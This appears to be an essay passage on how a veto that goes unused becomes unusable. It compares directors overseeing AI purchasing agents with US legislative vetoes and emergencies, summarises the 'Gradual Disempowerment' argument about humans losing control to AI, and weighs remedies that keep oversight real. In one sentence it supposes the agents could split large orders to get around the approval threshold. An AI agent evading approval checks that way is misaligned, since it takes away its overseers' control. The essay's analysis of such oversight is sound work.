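In most of Bradley and Morrison's cases, however, one branch extends its own power while the other watches, which is slightly different from leaving a veto unused. Purchasing agents could do the same by signing three-year supply contracts instead of placing single orders, if no director objected. The directors could still cancel any contract within 24 hours, but after that they could not veto the three years of purchases it covered. An essay in Balkinization (2025) raises this worry about American government, arguing that accumulated practice has sometimes dismantled constitutional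 safeguards.

Prakash seems right about legal validity. If two years of silence could destroy the directors' right to cancel orders, careful directors would have to cancel some good ones to protect it. But legal validity doesn't guarantee that people will comply when the power is used. Prakash complains that presidents now start wars and make international agreements without the votes that the Constitution requires, because repeated practice has made people accept it. Justice Robert Jackson took a similarly practical view in a 1952 case that Bradley and Morrison discuss, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

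### A veto that Congress lost in court

The American legislative veto shows how disuse differs from abolition. For about 50 years, Congress passed laws that gave powers to the president or to government agencies but let one or both houses cancel decisions by a simple vote. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, the two houses could end a national emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such vetoes were unconstitutional. After that, Congress could cancel a decision only by passing a new law, which the president could reject.

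Until that ruling, both houses of Congress could have ended an emergency by voting to do so, no matter how long they had gone without holding such a vote. Afterwards the same vote had no legal effect. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) describes the chance of Congress ever overriding a president as "vanishingly small" while politics is so partisan.

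The ruling may deserve less blame than it gets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that Congress had already failed to use its veto effectively before the court struck it down. The essay also notes that the legislative veto survives in practice, because agencies still often clear decisions with congressional committees, partly because they depend on those committees for money. Congress can therefore have more practical influence through its abolished veto than the British monarch has through the royal veto, which is still law.

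### How the costly company lost its veto

Three mechanisms could have brought the costly company to the point where using the veto would halt the business.

Custom makes an unused veto harder to use. After two years, staff and suppliers treat an order as final once the agents place it. A director who cancels one has to explain why it differs from the 240,000 before it, and the supplier may take offense.

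**The means of acting on a refusal disappear.** The company once employed buyers who knew which suppliers could deliver at short notice and whom to phone. It let them go because they had nothing to do, and lost their contacts and their knowledge of old disputes. This loss can happen even if the directors' own skills don't fade.

Other people make plans that depend on the veto going unused, and they can do this without knowing it exists. The warehouse manager gives up storage space because deliveries always arrive. The sales team promises customers fast delivery and agrees to penalties for late orders.

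The last two can be priced. Suppose the halt became expensive in stages:

| What has changed | Cost of cancelling an order | Would the directors stop an $80,000 mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: two buyers can take over | $20,000 | Yes |
| The buyers have left, so the company must hire temporary ones | $150,000 | No |
| The warehouse is smaller, so production soon stops | $350,000 | No |
| Customers can claim penalties for late delivery | $500,000 | No |

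The directors lost control over the packaging order at the first change, when the buyers left. They may not have noticed until much later, because each change looked like an ordinary saving and nobody asked them to approve a reduction in their own power.

Custom is probably the least serious of these problems for a company, because a determined person can break a custom in a day. Presidents treated George Washington's example of stepping down after two terms as a rule until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Vermeule also recounts how Thomas Jefferson established the custom of sending Congress the State of the Union message in writing, which Woodrow Wilson broke by delivering it in person, as presidents are now expected to do. Directors have clear legal authority and few outsiders care how they use it, so one well-explained cancellation might be enough to end a custom of not intervening.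 But hiring buyers and renting a warehouse takes months, and the directors have only 24 hours.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about dependence on a much larger scale in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They contend that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
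2. AI systems may come to do most of this more cheaply or better, so competition will push institutions to use them instead.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, even if people can still vote and own property.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Businesses that need few workers, for instance, can use their wealth to influence the government that regulates them.
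5. People could eventually be unable to reverse the process.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxes from citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less responsive to those citizens, though the evidence is disputed.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the costly company's trouble comes from competition as well as carelessness. Its directors might see exactly what they would lose if the buyers left and still let them go, because rivals without buyers charge less. Vetoes would give people very little control over the economy if every company kept one in its rules but none could afford to use it.

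Critics doubt that people would let their control lapse if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Owners could ask the systems to warn them about growing dependence and to help them reverse it. People can also control a company that does not need their labour. A retired shareholder, for example, can still vote to replace the board. Anyone who argues that control would lapse therefore has to explain why people with good advice and legal ownership would fail to use them.

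Defenders can answer that good advice doesn't solve a coordination problem. Each company might be told, correctly, that everyone would be safer if all companies kept human buyers, but that it would go bankrupt if it did so alone. This answer works well for industries with thin profit margins and close competition. It is weaker for companies that can absorb the cost, and governments can require every firm in an industry to keep a safeguard, as they require banks to hold capital. The later steps, in which whole societies pass the point of no return, are much more speculative than the claim that one company can lose the use of its veto.

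### Keeping a veto usable

An *expiry date* would end the agents' authority every six months unless the directors voted to renew it. The regular votes would work against custom by reminding everyone that the agents' authority is conditional. Similarly, a legislature's use of Canada's notwithstanding clause lapses after five years, so Quebec had to vote again in 2024 to keep protecting its law on religious symbols.

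But Quebec did renew, and renewal easily becomes a habit. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year, and they have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Suppliers may also charge more if an expiry date leaves them unsure who will be buying from them next year. And if the company can't operate without its agents, the directors will be under pressure to renew to avoid a halt, just as they are under pressure to accept a large order when the warehouse is empty.

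Alternatively, the company could change the default so that an order is blocked, not approved, if no director responds. Suppose orders over $50,000 wait until a director approves them, and that they make up 1% of the total. That is 100 approvals a month, or about one a day for each director. For these orders the veto is no longer dormant, so no custom against using it can form. Some reformers want the same change for national emergencies. A bill called the ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it.

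The obvious drawback is delay, since good orders stop as well as bad ones if all three directors are away. Approval can also become automatic, as it often does with coding agents. And somebody has to enforce the rule that orders stop without approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires presidents to end military action after 60 days if Congress hasn't authorised it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its operations in Libya past that limit by arguing that they didn't count as "hostilities". Purchasing agents could likewise split a large order into small ones to avoid needing approval.

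*Scheduled use* means stopping the agents at set times whether or not anything is wrong. The company might do all its purchasing by hand for one day every three months. This is a good remedy for dependence because the company has to keep people who can do the work, and the warehouse manager has to keep enough stock for the day. At $20,000 each time, it would cost $80,000 a year. The costly company, as it stands, would pay $2 million a year, which is a strong reason to start scheduled stops before the buyers leave.

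Scheduled use does less to counter custom, because everyone knows the veto is only a drill. If the king refused assent to one harmless bill a year by arrangement with his ministers, nobody would conclude that he could reject a bill because he disagreed with it. Directors who want to keep that power need to overrule the agents occasionally on the merits. They could do this over small disagreements, such as an acceptable but slightly expensive supplier, but they would then sometimes cancel orders that the company would be better off keeping.

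Finally, the company can *keep a working alternative* by paying two buyers $75,000 each to stay. Suppose the company places 120,000 orders a year, one in 10,000 is bad, each bad order would lose $80,000, and the directors stop 66% of the bad ones. They would stop about eight a year. Each cancellation saves $80,000 and costs $20,000, so keeping the buyers would let the company save a net $475,000 or so a year, well above their combined pay of $150,000.

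If the agents improve until only one order in 100,000 is bad, the saving falls to about $48,000, which is less than the buyers cost. They pay for themselves only while more than about one order in 32,000 is bad. A sensible finance department would therefore recommend dismissing them, on the assumption that the agents will stay reliable. If a software update made bad orders as common as before, the company would again want to cancel about eight orders a year, but each cancellation would now cost more than the mistake it corrected.
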